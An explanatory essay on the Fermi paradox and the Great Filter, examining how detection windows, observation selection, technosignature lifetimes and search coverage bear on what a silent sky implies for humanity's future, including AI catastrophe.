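# Detection windows and observation selection in the Fermi paradox: what a silent sky says about the Great Filter and AI catastrophe

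## The silent sky, the Great Filter and the limits of what can be seen

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the vast number of places where intelligent life could have arisen and the lack of any confirmed sign of it beyond Earth. Our galaxy has around 100 billion stars. Many have planets, and many of those planetary systems are much older than ours, so a civilisation there could have had millions or billions of years to send signals, travel, or build something large enough to see by telescope. Astronomers have listened for signals since 1960 and have confirmed none. Some people conclude that a "Great Filter" stops almost every planet from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. Others think that civilisations may be fairly common but that each is detectable only briefly. The dispute matters outside astronomy because the filter, if there is one, might lie in humanity's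 future.

### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the question over lunch at Los Alamos, very probably in the summer of 1950. For *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report, Jones collected letters from the three other physicists at the table, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Each remembered a slightly different wording of "Where is everybody?" Only York remembered what followed. He recalled that Fermi worked through the chances of Earth-like planets, of life, of humans and of lasting high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. Fermi then suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough. York warned that his memory of these last remarks was hazy.

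Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that aliens exist. He traces the phrase "Fermi paradox" to 1977 and the argument behind it to the astronomer Michael Hart. Gray seems right about who published first. But he quotes York's hazy list of reasons and omits the calculation York put before it, which suggests that Fermi did find the absence of aliens odd. A reply to Gray, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), points out that the problem remains whatever it is called.

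Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the observation, which he called "Fact A", that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He argued that if there were others in the Galaxy, they would eventually have learned to travel between stars and settled the Galaxy as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. He spent most of the paper trying to rule out other explanations for their absence.

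Hart thought the fuel needed for interstellar travel was modest. He calculated that a fusion-powered ship flying at a tenth of the speed of light would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and slow down again. At that speed, colonies that send out further colonies would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly double that if each colony pauses for as long as a voyage takes. Other civilizations could still be on their way only if they had set out within the last 2 million years, which is the last five-thousandth of the Galaxy's roughly 10-billion-year history.

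The remaining explanations are behavioural, such as that alien civilisations prefer contemplation, blow themselves up or keep Earth as a nature reserve. Hart argued that any such explanation must hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history, since a single exception would be enough to fill the Galaxy. For the same reason, he rejected the idea that visitors came and left, which would not explain why no others came and stayed.

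Gray replies that Hart takes for granted that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they settled, and that they would remain for millions or billions of years. Hart thinks it implausible that all of 10,000 civilisations destroyed themselves, but allows that one or two might have. His argument therefore counts strongly against the Galaxy having held many civilisations, but only weakly against its having held two or three.

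### No signals, and no visible occupation

Searchers have found no signals, and no one has visibly occupied our surroundings. People often conflate these two observations, but they support quite different conclusions.

The lack of signals is only as informative as the searches behind it. Gray notes that radio surveys had covered a small part of the usable spectrum and had typically watched each position in the sky for only minutes, so they could easily have missed an intermittent transmitter.

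We don't need a special search to notice the lack of occupation. Nobody has dismantled Jupiter or rebuilt the asteroid belt, and astronomers explain the stars and galaxies they see by ordinary physical processes. This is fairly solid evidence against civilisations that spread and alter what they occupy, but not against one that stays at home, even if it broadcasts for a million years.

### The Drake equation and the meaning of L

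The usual tool for thinking about signals is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose signals we could detect now. R is the number of suitable stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. Life appears on a fraction f_l of habitable planets, a fraction f_i of planets with life produce intelligence, and a fraction f_c of intelligent species develop detectable technology. L, the communicative lifetime, is the average number of years for which a civilisation sends out signals.

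The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation*, an introductory page by the astronomer Seth Shostak, compares estimating N, the number of civilisations transmitting now, to estimating the number of students at a university, which is the number who enter each year multiplied by the number of years each one stays. The first six factors give the yearly intake of new transmitting civilisations, and L is how many years each one transmits. The people at Green Bank guessed an intake of about one a year, which makes N equal to L. If civilisations transmit for 10,000 years, as Drake suggested, about 10,000 are transmitting now, and if they transmit for a century, about 100 are.

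L ends when a civilisation stops transmitting, even if it flourishes for another million years. The equation also has no term for expansion, so a civilisation that settles a thousand star systems counts the same as one that never leaves home.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) report that published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. They think the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses, and they show this with a toy example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44. If each factor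 is instead drawn at random from its range, some of the products are tiny, and the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average is still 100, because crowded galaxies offset the empty ones.

The numbers in the toy example are arbitrary, but when Sandberg, Drexler and Ord recombined other researchers' published guesses for each Drake factor, they still got a 30% chance that N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, is below one. They conclude that the silence should not surprise anyone and gives no ground for pessimism about human survival. This is more compatible with the Great Filter than it sounds. If the galaxy is empty because life hardly ever starts, then the origin of life is a filter that we have already passed.

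### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, turned the lack of visible occupation into a claim about probability. The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that dead matter at a given site leads to lasting life that spreads across space. Hanson listed the steps on the way, and said that the list was probably incomplete:

1. A suitable star system, with organic material
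2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An "explosion" of colonisation

Hanson's Great Filter ends with a lasting expansion that visibly changes what it reaches. He calls an expansion lasting once it has outgrown any single disaster, such as a supernova, that could end it. A civilisation that survives around its own star for a billion years without expanding has not passed the filter, and neither has one that permanently bans colonisation. The founders need not survive, however. Hanson's likely colonists include machine intelligences, and he remarked to Howell (2014), in *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space*, that if machines ended a civilisation, the machines would presumably spread and leave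 traces themselves.

There are about 10^22 stars in the observable universe, and as far as anyone can tell none has produced such an expansion that has reached us. So the chance of a star passing the filter is probably not much better than one in 10^22. No single step has to be that improbable, because, as Hanson pointed out, eleven steps that each have a one in a hundred chance would together give one in 10^22. His eleven were about nine difficult biological steps, the right kind of planet, and a last step in which a species like ours either gets through or destroys itself.

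An early filter is one whose improbable steps lie mostly before humanity's present stage, and a late filter is one whose improbable steps lie mostly after it. A late filter is bad news because the more civilisations have reached our stage without spreading to us, the worse our own prospects look. Suppose that one star in 10^10 produces a civilisation at our level. Then about a trillion civilisations have reached that level, and if all of them had time to reach us and none did, the chance of getting from here to lasting expansion is probably no better than about one in a trillion. If only one star in 10^22 produces such a civilisation, we may well be the only one, and the silence is not evidence about our chances from here.

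A late filter would also have to be extremely reliable. Hanson noted that even if only one world in a million at our stage escaped nuclear war or ecological disaster, most of the filter would remain unexplained. He thinks most of it lies in biology.

This reasoning is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) argues that finding microbes there that had arisen independently of life on Earth would suggest that life starts easily and has done so millions of times across the Galaxy. The origin of life could then no longer account for much of the filter, and the improbable steps would have to come later, possibly after us. The fossil of a trilobite would be worse news, since it would suggest that more of the early steps are easy, and a vertebrate would be worse still. Independence matters because, as Hanson observed, we would know little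 more than before if a meteorite had carried life from one planet to the other.

Finding life on Mars would be strong evidence that life starts easily, but a lifeless Mars would do little to show how rare life is, because we would expect one whether life starts on one planet in a thousand or one in 10^20. Evidence from failed searches accumulates slowly. According to *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020), if a telescope examined 60 potentially habitable planets and found no sign of life, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that life exists on at most 5% of such planets.

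Whether detecting other civilisations would be good news depends on whether the endpoint is survival or expansion. For Hanson, a radio signal from another civilisation would be bad news, because it would mean that others had reached our stage and still not filled the sky. Haqq-Misra and his colleagues repeat that reasoning, but they also argue that abundant technosignatures (remotely observable signs of technology) would be cause for celebration, because they would show that many civilisations had survived their early, energy-intensive stage. Both can be right, because finding many civilisations that had survived without spreading would be encouraging about humanity's survival but discouraging about its expansion.

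### What an observer is in a position to see

Even a perfect telescope could detect only what lies in our past light cone, which is all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. If a civilisation began transmitting 500 years ago from a star 1,000 light years away, its signals are still on their way, so we can infer nothing about it from not hearing them.

A second limit is that the searcher's instruments must suit the civilisation's technology. An old AM radio loses a station that switches to digital, even though the station is still broadcasting. The detection window, τ_d, is the time for which a given searcher's instruments could detect a civilisation's technosignatures. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) credits the idea to Carl Sagan in 1973 and uses Earth as an example. From about 1930 to 1990, a few powerful narrowband transmitters dominated our radio signature.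 Since then we have moved to huge numbers of weak, broadband digital devices, while most searches still look for narrowband signals. In Garrett's model, which *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) also sets out, faster technical progress shortens the window. The window can also outlast the civilisation, if its builders leave behind an automatic beacon or some enormous structure.

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain an observer, or an instrument, able to record it. A pollster who phones people to ask whether they have a telephone, for example, will find that they all do. Bostrom's example from astronomy is that most of the planets known around other stars when he wrote were giants, because small ones were so hard to detect. He applies the same caution to Earth, since every observer will find that intelligent life arose on its home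 planet, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a million billion. We therefore can't conclude from Earth alone that intelligent life must arise on many planets. How to correct for this effect is disputed, and two rival rules, the self-indication assumption and the self-sampling assumption, can give very different answers.

### From silence to the human future

Anyone who wants to get from the silent sky to a conclusion about humanity's prospects has to answer a series of questions:

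1. How long is a civilisation visible? This depends on L, on τ_d, and on how far apart the two can drift.
2. Would we have caught it? A signal that crossed the Earth while no one was listening on the right frequency is not evidence of absence.
3. Do some civilisations expand? If even a few do, the lack of visible occupation counts for much more than the lack of signals.
4. When could they have arisen? Those that started too late, or too far away, are outside our past light cone.
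5. Where is the filter? Silence limits the chance of the whole journey from dead matter to lasting expansion, and it takes further evidence to divide that chance between past and future.
6. What does our own existence add? We could only have found ourselves on a planet where the early steps succeeded.
7. What follows for AI? A catastrophe that ends a civilisation and leaves nothing behind would help to explain an empty sky. An AI that replaced its makers and then spread between the stars would not.

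## Estimating how long a civilisation stays detectable

Carl Sagan made an early estimate of the detection window in *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973). He argued that a civilisation far ahead of ours would use technologies and even laws of nature that we have not discovered, and would probably have little interest in talking to us. He supposed that the "communication horizon", beyond which we could not communicate with a civilisation, might lie about 1,000 years in our future. Using earlier and admittedly crude estimates of the number of civilisations, he calculated that we could communicate with only about one in 10,000 of the Galaxy's technical civilisations, and that the nearest of these would be about 10,000 light years away.

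On Sagan's figures, we could detect a technical civilisation for 1,000 years, or one ten-thousandth of its life, which implies an average lifetime of about 10 million years. As an exception, he allowed that a few very advanced societies might deliberately call newcomers using "antique communication modes".

### Garrett's formula

Sagan's 1,000 years was a guess, and it was the same for every civilisation. *Blink and you'll miss it* replaces it with a formula in which the window depends on how fast a civilisation's technology improves. Garrett restated the formula in July 2026. It starts from exponential growth:

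K(t) = K_0 e^(αt)

K is the civilisation's level of technology, K_0 is its level when growth begins, t is the time in years and α is the growth rate per year. We can detect the civilisation only while K lies between a lower limit, K_min, and an upper limit, K_max. Below K_min its signals are too weak to notice across interstellar distances. Above K_max it relies on physics that we don't know how to observe. Setting K(t) equal to each limit and solving for t gives the times at which the window opens and closes:

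t_1 = (1/α) ln(K_min / K_0)

t_2 = (1/α) ln(K_max / K_0)

Subtracting the first from the second makes K_0 cancel and leaves the length of the window:

τ_d = (1/α) ln(K_max / K_min)

It is easier to think of this in doublings. Since α is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, τ_d is just the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between K_min and K_max. Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a million-fold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. A million is about 20 doublings, so the window is about 20 doubling times:

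| Growth | Doubling time | α per year | Detection window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (pre-industrial) | 100 years | 0.007 | about 2,000 years |
| Moderate (late 20th century) | 25 years | 0.03 | about 500 years |
| Rapid (early AI era) | 5 years | 0.14 | about 100 years |
| Post-biological (run by superintelligent machines) | about 8 months or less | 1 or more | under 20 years |

The million-fold range is a guess, but the result is not very sensitive to it. A 10^15-fold range would be 50 doublings instead of 20, which would make each window two and a half times as long.

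*Blink and you'll miss it* then replaces L in the Drake equation with τ_d. With optimistic values for the chances of life, intelligence and technology, about one detectable civilisation arises in the Galaxy per century, so with a window of 100 to 200 years only one or two would be detectable at any time. With a window of 20 years, there would usually be none.

The formula also implies that searches are more likely to find civilisations that develop slowly. Suppose half of all civilisations double their technology every 100 years and the other half every 5 years. The slow ones stay detectable for 2,000 years and the fast ones for 100, so at any moment we could detect 20 slow ones for every fast one.

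Garrett calls the effect a "transcendence filter", meaning that civilisations outgrow our ability to notice them and need not have died out. He had asked in a 2024 paper whether AI might make civilisations rare. The transcendence filter is not a Great Filter in Hanson's sense, because a civilisation could become undetectable to our radio telescopes and still spread across the Galaxy. Garrett goes too far when he describes the silence as evidence of extreme technological disparity. An empty galaxy would also be silent, so we can't tell from silence alone which explanation is right.

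### What the formula assumes

K has no unit, and it is hard to say what it measures. *Blink and you'll miss it* uses a growth rate averaged over all of a civilisation's technologies, guided by the designer Buckminster Fuller's estimate that human knowledge doubled about every 100 years until 1900 and every 25 years by 1950. But the formula combines this civilisation-wide rate with the million-fold range, which describes how much a single technology improves before something replaces it. To estimate how long a planet's television broadcasts are detectable, we would want to know when its transmitters became strong enough and when people switched them off. We can infer little about either date from the general growth of its knowledge.

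Assuming steady exponential growth is less of a problem than it seems, as long as growth continues. A single technology usually improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Garrett responds that new technologies take over as old ones level off, and that AI speeds up all of them. If the pace changes, we can still count doublings. A civilisation whose technology doubles every 25 years for a century and every 5 years after that would complete 4 doublings in the first 100 years and the other 16 in the next 80, so its detection window would be 180 years.

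But a civilisation that levels off after 19 of the 20 doublings never reaches K_max, and we could detect it for as long as it lasts. Garrett mentions several reasons a civilisation might level off, including physical limits on energy use and a deliberate decision to stop. Even a few such civilisations would change the answer, because the Drake equation uses the average window. Suppose 999 civilisations out of 1,000 pass through the window in 20 years, while one levels off inside it and survives for a million years. The average window is then about 1,020 years, and nearly all of it comes from the one exception. With Garrett's optimistic factors, we would expect about ten detectable civilisations in the Galaxy instead of 0.2.

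The argument depends most on the assumption that everything beyond K_max is invisible. Any civilisation that uses energy has to get rid of it as heat, however advanced its machines are. If its energy use grows with its technology, it becomes easier to see, at least with an infrared telescope. Garrett accepts this, and recommends looking for waste heat and enormous structures because we could detect them whatever technology produced them, and because they should last much longer than τ_d. *Blink and you'll miss it* suggests that such structures might persist for millions of years. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the detectable window of a post-biological civilisation is "cosmologically negligible".

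Garrett could reply that technology might advance without using much more energy, and so without producing much more heat to detect. That may be true, but it is a further assumption about how advanced civilisations behave, and the formula doesn't support it. An advanced civilisation might also improve its radio beacons instead of abandoning them, as *Blink and you'll miss it* acknowledges, because concentrating power in a narrow band is an efficient way to be noticed at any level of technology.

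K_min and K_max depend on our instruments, which are improving. If we learned to detect signals a thousand times weaker and technologies a thousand times more advanced, the range between them would grow from 20 doublings to 40, and every detection window would double in length.

### Putting AI's growth rate into the formula

*Blink and you'll miss it* mentions that AI performance is doubling every quarter, so AI progress is one candidate for the growth rate. One common measure of progress is the length of task that an AI system can complete reliably, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of this measure at about four months. At that rate, twenty doublings take 80 months, so the formula gives a detection window of about seven years.

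That number has little bearing on how long a civilisation stays detectable. Twenty doublings would take an AI system from tasks that need a minute of human work to tasks that need about eight working years, but they would not change the power of a single radar or television transmitter. AI might eventually lead people to replace those transmitters, though only as fast as construction and investment allowed. AI progress could even make a planet easier to detect, since computers turn the electricity they use into heat.

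Garrett doesn't use the AI rate directly either. He sets the doubling time in his "rapid" case at five years because the fastest growth is confined to a few technologies. That figure is still a judgement about technology in general, and he has no measurement of how fast emissions change.

### Earth as the one known case

We have a record of how our own civilisation's emissions changed. Sullivan, Brown and Wetherill (1978), in *Eavesdropping*, worked out what a distant astronomer could learn from radio waves that leak from Earth. The most detectable sources were a few military radars that gave early warning of missiles, and ordinary television broadcasts. They modelled more than 2,000 television transmitters and found that an observer could learn a good deal about Earth by tracking changes in the strength and frequency of the carrier waves, the steady signals on which stations send their pictures.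 They did not think the observer could make out the programmes.

These signals were detectable over shorter distances than people often imagine, and the distance depends on the receiving telescope. According to *Xenology*, a survey of the study of extraterrestrial life, Sullivan calculated that a radio dish like the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico could detect a strong television station from 1.8 light years away and an early-warning radar from 18. The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over 4 light years away, so astronomers there with a similar dish could have detected our radars but not our television, even at the height of the broadcasting era. With something like Cyclops, a huge array of dishes that engineers had proposed, they could have detected television carriers from as far as 25 light years.

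Since then cable and the internet have taken much of television's audience, and mobile phone masts have spread over most of the inhabited world. Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur (2023), in *Simulation of the Earth's radio-leakage from mobile towers*, estimated how the masts' radio emission would appear from three nearby stars. They took the masts from a public database with more than 30 million entries, grouped them into large map squares, and added up the power they would send towards each star as the Earth turned. A mast sends most of its power towards the horizon, so a distant observer would receive the most from it as the Earth's rotation carried it into or out of view.

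The total peaked at about 4 gigawatts, from masts on the east coast of China. A telescope as sensitive as the one at Green Bank could not detect this even from within 10 light years. The database is incomplete and the model leaves out 5G, so the true figure is probably higher. Garrett is right that many weak digital transmitters have displaced a few strong broadcasters, but Saide and his colleagues note that military radars are still the most powerful source of Earth's radio leakage, as they were in 1978.

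Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, asked how far away a copy of our own civilisation could detect us. They compared many kinds of technosignature, using the strongest examples that humans have produced and instruments that we either have or are planning. Some of their results were:

| Earth's technosignature | Maximum distance (light years) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
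| Planetary radar | 12,000 | Occasional beams, with the power of the former Arecibo radar |
| Signals to spacecraft from NASA's Deep Space Network | 65 | Regular beams aimed at spacecraft |
| Laser link to spacecraft | 5.9 | Observer can separate Earth from the Sun |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 | 1980 peak level, no clouds, a planned space telescope |
| 4G mobile masts | 4.0 | The planned Square Kilometre Array |
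| Transmitter like Voyager's | 0.97 | The same array |
| City lights | 0.036 | A planned space telescope |

The radar can be detected from much farther away because it concentrates enormous power into a narrow beam and a very narrow range of frequencies. But it is a poor guide to how visible Earth usually is, because an observer 12,000 light years away would have to lie in the path of a beam that astronomers had aimed at an asteroid or planet, and be looking during the short time when the beam went past. None of our radar signals has travelled close to that far yet. The masts transmit constantly and in many directions, but even the Square Kilometre Array would not quite detect them from the nearest star.

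Earth's technosignatures have not appeared and disappeared together, so a single level of technology can't describe them. Planetary radar is more recent than television and is detectable at thousands of times the distance. Nitrogen dioxide in the air has fallen to between a half and a third of its peak as people have cleaned up engines and power stations, so this technosignature has weakened without any need for technology based on unknown physics. Earth's first technosignature may be far older than radio. Sheikh and colleagues note that farming may have altered the carbon dioxide and methane in the atmosphere 6,000 or 7,000 years ago, although researchers still debate how much of that change humans caused.

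### Technology that outlasts its makers

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, distinguish how long a technosignature lasts from how long the species that produced it lasts, and think that searchers should care most about how long the technosignature lasts. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, argue that technosignatures may be long-lived because a civilisation's technology can outlast it.

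*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) collects estimates of how long a civilisation's traces last, and they vary enormously. Nitrogen dioxide disappears within days of the last emission. The refrigerant gases CFC-11 and CFC-12 have atmospheric lifetimes of about 55 and 140 years, while carbon tetrafluoride, an industrial gas, lasts for about 50,000 years. Satellites in low orbit fall within decades, but a dense belt of satellites in high orbit could take tens of thousands of years to break up. A rigid structure around a star might drift or collapse within a few thousand years if no one maintained it, but a swarm of separate solar collectors could last much longer.

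An object can survive for a long time without being detectable. The Voyager probes may stay intact for billions of years, but they are so small and slow that another civilisation would practically have to run into one to find it. Sheikh and colleagues found that present instruments could not detect the dimming that Earth's belt of satellites causes as it passes in front of the Sun. Earlier studies had imagined belts at least a million times denser. Durable relics would therefore greatly lengthen the detection window for civilisations that build on a large scale, but would hardly lengthen it for one like ours.

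### Lindy's law

Active transmitters, unlike relics, need power and maintenance. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, therefore expect long-lived transmissions to be rarer than short-lived ones. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on lasting. It leads to a power law, in which the share of transmissions that last for a time L is proportional to L^(−s), so a larger s makes long transmissions rarer. Balbi and Grimaldi let lifetimes run from one year to a billion years.

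The transmissions we detect would tend to last longer than average. If new transmissions begin at a constant rate over the Galaxy's history, one that lasts for 1,000 years is a hundred times as likely to be passing Earth now as one that lasts for 10. If the share of all transmissions with lifetime L is proportional to L^(−s), the share of detected ones is proportional to L × L^(−s), or L^(1−s). When s is 3, Balbi and Grimaldi find that 95% of all transmissions last less than about 4.5 years, and 95% of detected ones last less than 20. They conclude that the first signal we find need not come from a very old transmitter, contrary to earlier arguments.

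This depends heavily on how one states Lindy's law. If the *average* remaining life of a transmission equals its present age, s is 3, and half of the transmissions we detect would last less than two years. If the *median* remaining life equals its present age, so that a transmission has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, s is 2. In that case 95% of transmissions would still last less than 20 years, but half of those we detected would last more than 30,000 years. Balbi and Grimaldi mention both versions, and we know nothing about alien transmitters that would let us choose between them.

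The 20-year figure also depends on the shortest lifetime Balbi and Grimaldi allow. When s is 3, the 95% limit for detected transmissions is 20 times that minimum, so a minimum of 100 years would give a limit of 2,000 years. Blanco and colleagues cite the result as showing that the first detected technosignature would probably last less than a century whenever s is 2 or more. With Balbi and Grimaldi's range of lifetimes, that is true only when s is above about 2.65. When s is 2, the 95% limit is hundreds of millions of years.

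### Collapse and recovery

The estimates so far treat the window as one unbroken period. Blanco and colleagues allowed for civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. They simulated ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years, running each one 200 times with slightly different numbers. Each year that a civilisation is active, its technology grows a little and its resources shrink. It collapses when its resources run out or a random disaster strikes, then lies dormant for some decades before restarting with part of its original resources.

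A civilisation's duty cycle is the fraction of the time that it is active. This ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across the ten futures, seven of which collapsed in every run. Blanco and colleagues multiply the duty cycle by the 1,000 years to get an effective detectable time, which they suggest using in place of L in the Drake equation.

We can reproduce by hand the lowest duty cycle, which belongs to a future called "Living with the Land". The civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is dormant for 100 years, then restarts with a tenth of its original stock, 60 units, which last 24 years before it collapses again. Over 1,000 years it is active for the first 240 years and for six later periods of 24 years. That is 384 years in total, a duty cycle of 0.38. The result follows directly from the starting values, which Blanco and colleagues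 say they chose to fit each story and did not take from observations.

A civilisation can also be active without being detectable. In the simulation, a civilisation counts as detectable whenever it has any resources left, regardless of its technology. In "Living with the Land", each collapse destroys four-fifths of the civilisation's technology. After the third collapse, its technology never recovers to a fifth of its starting level, but the civilisation still counts as detectable during each active period.

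Blanco and colleagues suggest that low duty cycles may explain the silence, but their own numbers make this a weak explanation. A duty cycle of 0.38 would reduce the number of detectable civilisations in a galaxy from 10,000 to 3,800. They point out that two intermittent civilisations can see each other only when both are active, which multiplies the two duty cycles. But we already know that we are active, so only the other civilisation's duty cycle reduces our chance of seeing it. Intermittent activity could explain the silence only if civilisations were dormant for nearly all of their lives, which does not happen in any of the ten futures.

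Lasting pollution would shrink the effect further. Blanco and colleagues allow for this by adding the lifetime of a gas to the time the civilisation is active. With a duty cycle of 0.38 and CFC-12, this gives about 520 detectable years out of 1,000. But they add the lifetime only once, however many collapses there are. If each dormant period lasts 100 years, about half of the CFC-12 would still be in the air when the civilisation recovered. If a telescope could detect that much, the gas might stay detectable through every dormant period, and the planet would look inhabited almost all the time.

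### Signs of a bad estimate

A single detection window for a civilisation is suspect if it's given without saying what the observer is looking for, with which instrument and from how far away. Earth's television, radar and air pollution each have a different window, and the window for television depends on whether the observer has a single large dish or a huge array. People who say that Earth has been detectable for about a century usually mean only that radio waves have been leaving it for that long.

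Another bad sign is that L and τ_d are swapped. This is an easy mistake because not everyone uses L as Drake did. Balbi and Grimaldi use it for the lifetime of a single technosignature, and Blanco and colleagues use it for how long a civilisation remains detectable.

Suppose one new transmitting civilisation appears in the Galaxy each year, as the people at Green Bank guessed, and each transmits for 10,000 years but is detectable to us for only 100. At any time, 10,000 civilisations are transmitting and we could detect 100 of them. Anyone who assumes that civilisations are detectable for the full 10,000 years will expect a hundred times too many detectable signals and find the silence more surprising than it is. The opposite mistake is to assume that they transmit for only the 100 years in which we can detect them. This may be taken as evidence that civilisations destroy themselves after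 a century, although in this example they only changed their transmitters.

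## Working out whether our search would have caught a signal

The number of civilisations we should have found depends on the detection window, how often new civilisations appear, whether their signals are passing the Earth while we look, and whether we notice them.

### How many signals are crossing the Earth

Suppose a civilisation transmits in all directions for 10,000 years and then stops. Its first signals spread out as a sphere that grows at the speed of light, and its last signals follow as a second sphere, 10,000 light years behind. The transmission fills the shell between the two, which stays 10,000 light years thick however far it travels. We can detect the civilisation only while the shell passes over us, which takes 10,000 years. In general, a transmission detectable for τ_d years fills a shell τ_d light years thick.

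Grimaldi, Marcy and colleagues (2018), in *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy*, calculated how many of these shells we should expect to be inside at any moment. Frank Drake was one of the four. If B is the number of civilisations that start transmitting in the Galaxy each year, and B is steady, the average number of shells crossing the Earth is

B × τ_d

New shells reach us at the same rate as new civilisations appear, and each takes τ_d years to pass. If one civilisation appears per century and each is detectable for 10,000 years, about 100 signals are crossing the Earth now. Distance doesn't affect the count, because a shell from the far side of the Galaxy arrives later than one from nearby but takes just as long to pass.

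We could also detect a signal whether or not its senders still exist. Suppose one civilisation appears every 10,000 years and each transmits for 10,000 years, so that on average one is transmitting at any time. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so about 11 shells of signals would be crossing some part of it, most of them from civilisations that had stopped transmitting. On average one of those shells would be crossing the Earth, probably from an extinct civilisation, while the living one's signals would still be on their way.

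For B, Grimaldi and colleagues use the astrophysicist Richard Gott's rough upper estimate of 0.01 a year, or one civilisation per century. They also estimate that the Galaxy has 20 to 40 billion warm, Earth-sized planets. Gott's figure isn't a firm limit, because B would be several a year if each of those planets produced a civilisation after several billion years.

All of this assumes that civilisations transmit in every direction. If they use beams, we have to multiply B by the fraction of the sky that a typical sender's beams cover. Arecibo's planetary radar had a beam two arcminutes wide, which covers about one 50-millionth of the sky.

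### The chance of silence

Let g be the fraction of detectable signals crossing the Earth that our searches would have noticed. The window τ_d already accounts for whether our instruments could pick up a signal if used correctly, so g covers only whether we looked in the right direction, at the right frequency and at the right time, and recognised the signal.

The average number of detections is then B·τ_d·g. If signals arrive independently of one another, and we notice or miss each one independently, the number we detect follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of detecting none is

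P(silence) = e^(−B·τ_d·g)

The first two rows below use a B of 0.01 a year and a g of 0.001, which means we would notice one signal in a thousand. If civilisations are detectable for 100 years, one signal is crossing the Earth on average, we expect 0.001 detections, and the chance of hearing nothing is 99.9%. If they are detectable for a million years, the average rises to 10,000 signals, we expect 10 detections, and the chance of hearing nothing falls to about 0.005%.

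| B per year | τ_d (years) | g | Signals crossing Earth | Expected detections | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

If we were certain of B and g, silence would favour the short window over the long one by about 22,000 to 1. But we aren't. In the third row, civilisations last for a million years but are very rary, and in the fourth they are common and long-lived but we have hardly searched. Silence is almost as likely in both cases as with a window of a century.

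Silence therefore limits only the product B·τ_d·g, which is the expected number of detections. If that number were above 3, the chance of hearing nothing would be below 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that it is less than about 3. Concluding from this that civilisations are short-lived requires independent evidence about B and g.

The assumption that we miss signals independently is also doubtful. Suppose g is 0.001 because there is one chance in a thousand that civilisations use the kind of signal we look for, and we would notice them all if they did. With 10,000 signals crossing the Earth, the chance of silence would then be 99.9% instead of 0.005%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between. Different civilisations might well use different signals, but most of our radio searches concentrate on narrowband ones, so we could miss many transmitters for the same reason.

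The formula treats our search as if it happened at a single moment, but people have been looking since 1960, and new shells have had time to arrive. *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (Grimaldi, 2023) allows for this by adding the length of the search to τ_d. Sixty years of searching would raise the average number of signals from 1 to 1.6 in the first row of the table and make no noticeable difference in the second.

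Grimaldi then supposes that we heard nothing because nothing crossed the Earth in those 60 years, and concludes that fewer than about one to five transmissions would start per century in the whole Galaxy. At the upper figure, an average of three new transmissions would reach the Earth in 60 years, and the chance of getting none would be 5%. The limit doesn't depend on how long the transmissions last, because he assumes that the Earth was outside every shell at the start of the period and asks only whether a new one would have reached it.

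The lower figure comes from starting with a more pessimistic view of how common transmissions are. The starting view has an even larger effect on how long we should expect to wait for the next signal to arrive. Given the same evidence, the median wait is 60 years on the most optimistic view and 1,800 years on the least optimistic. Nobody has confirmed a detection, but a signal may still have crossed the Earth.

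### Signals that have already passed

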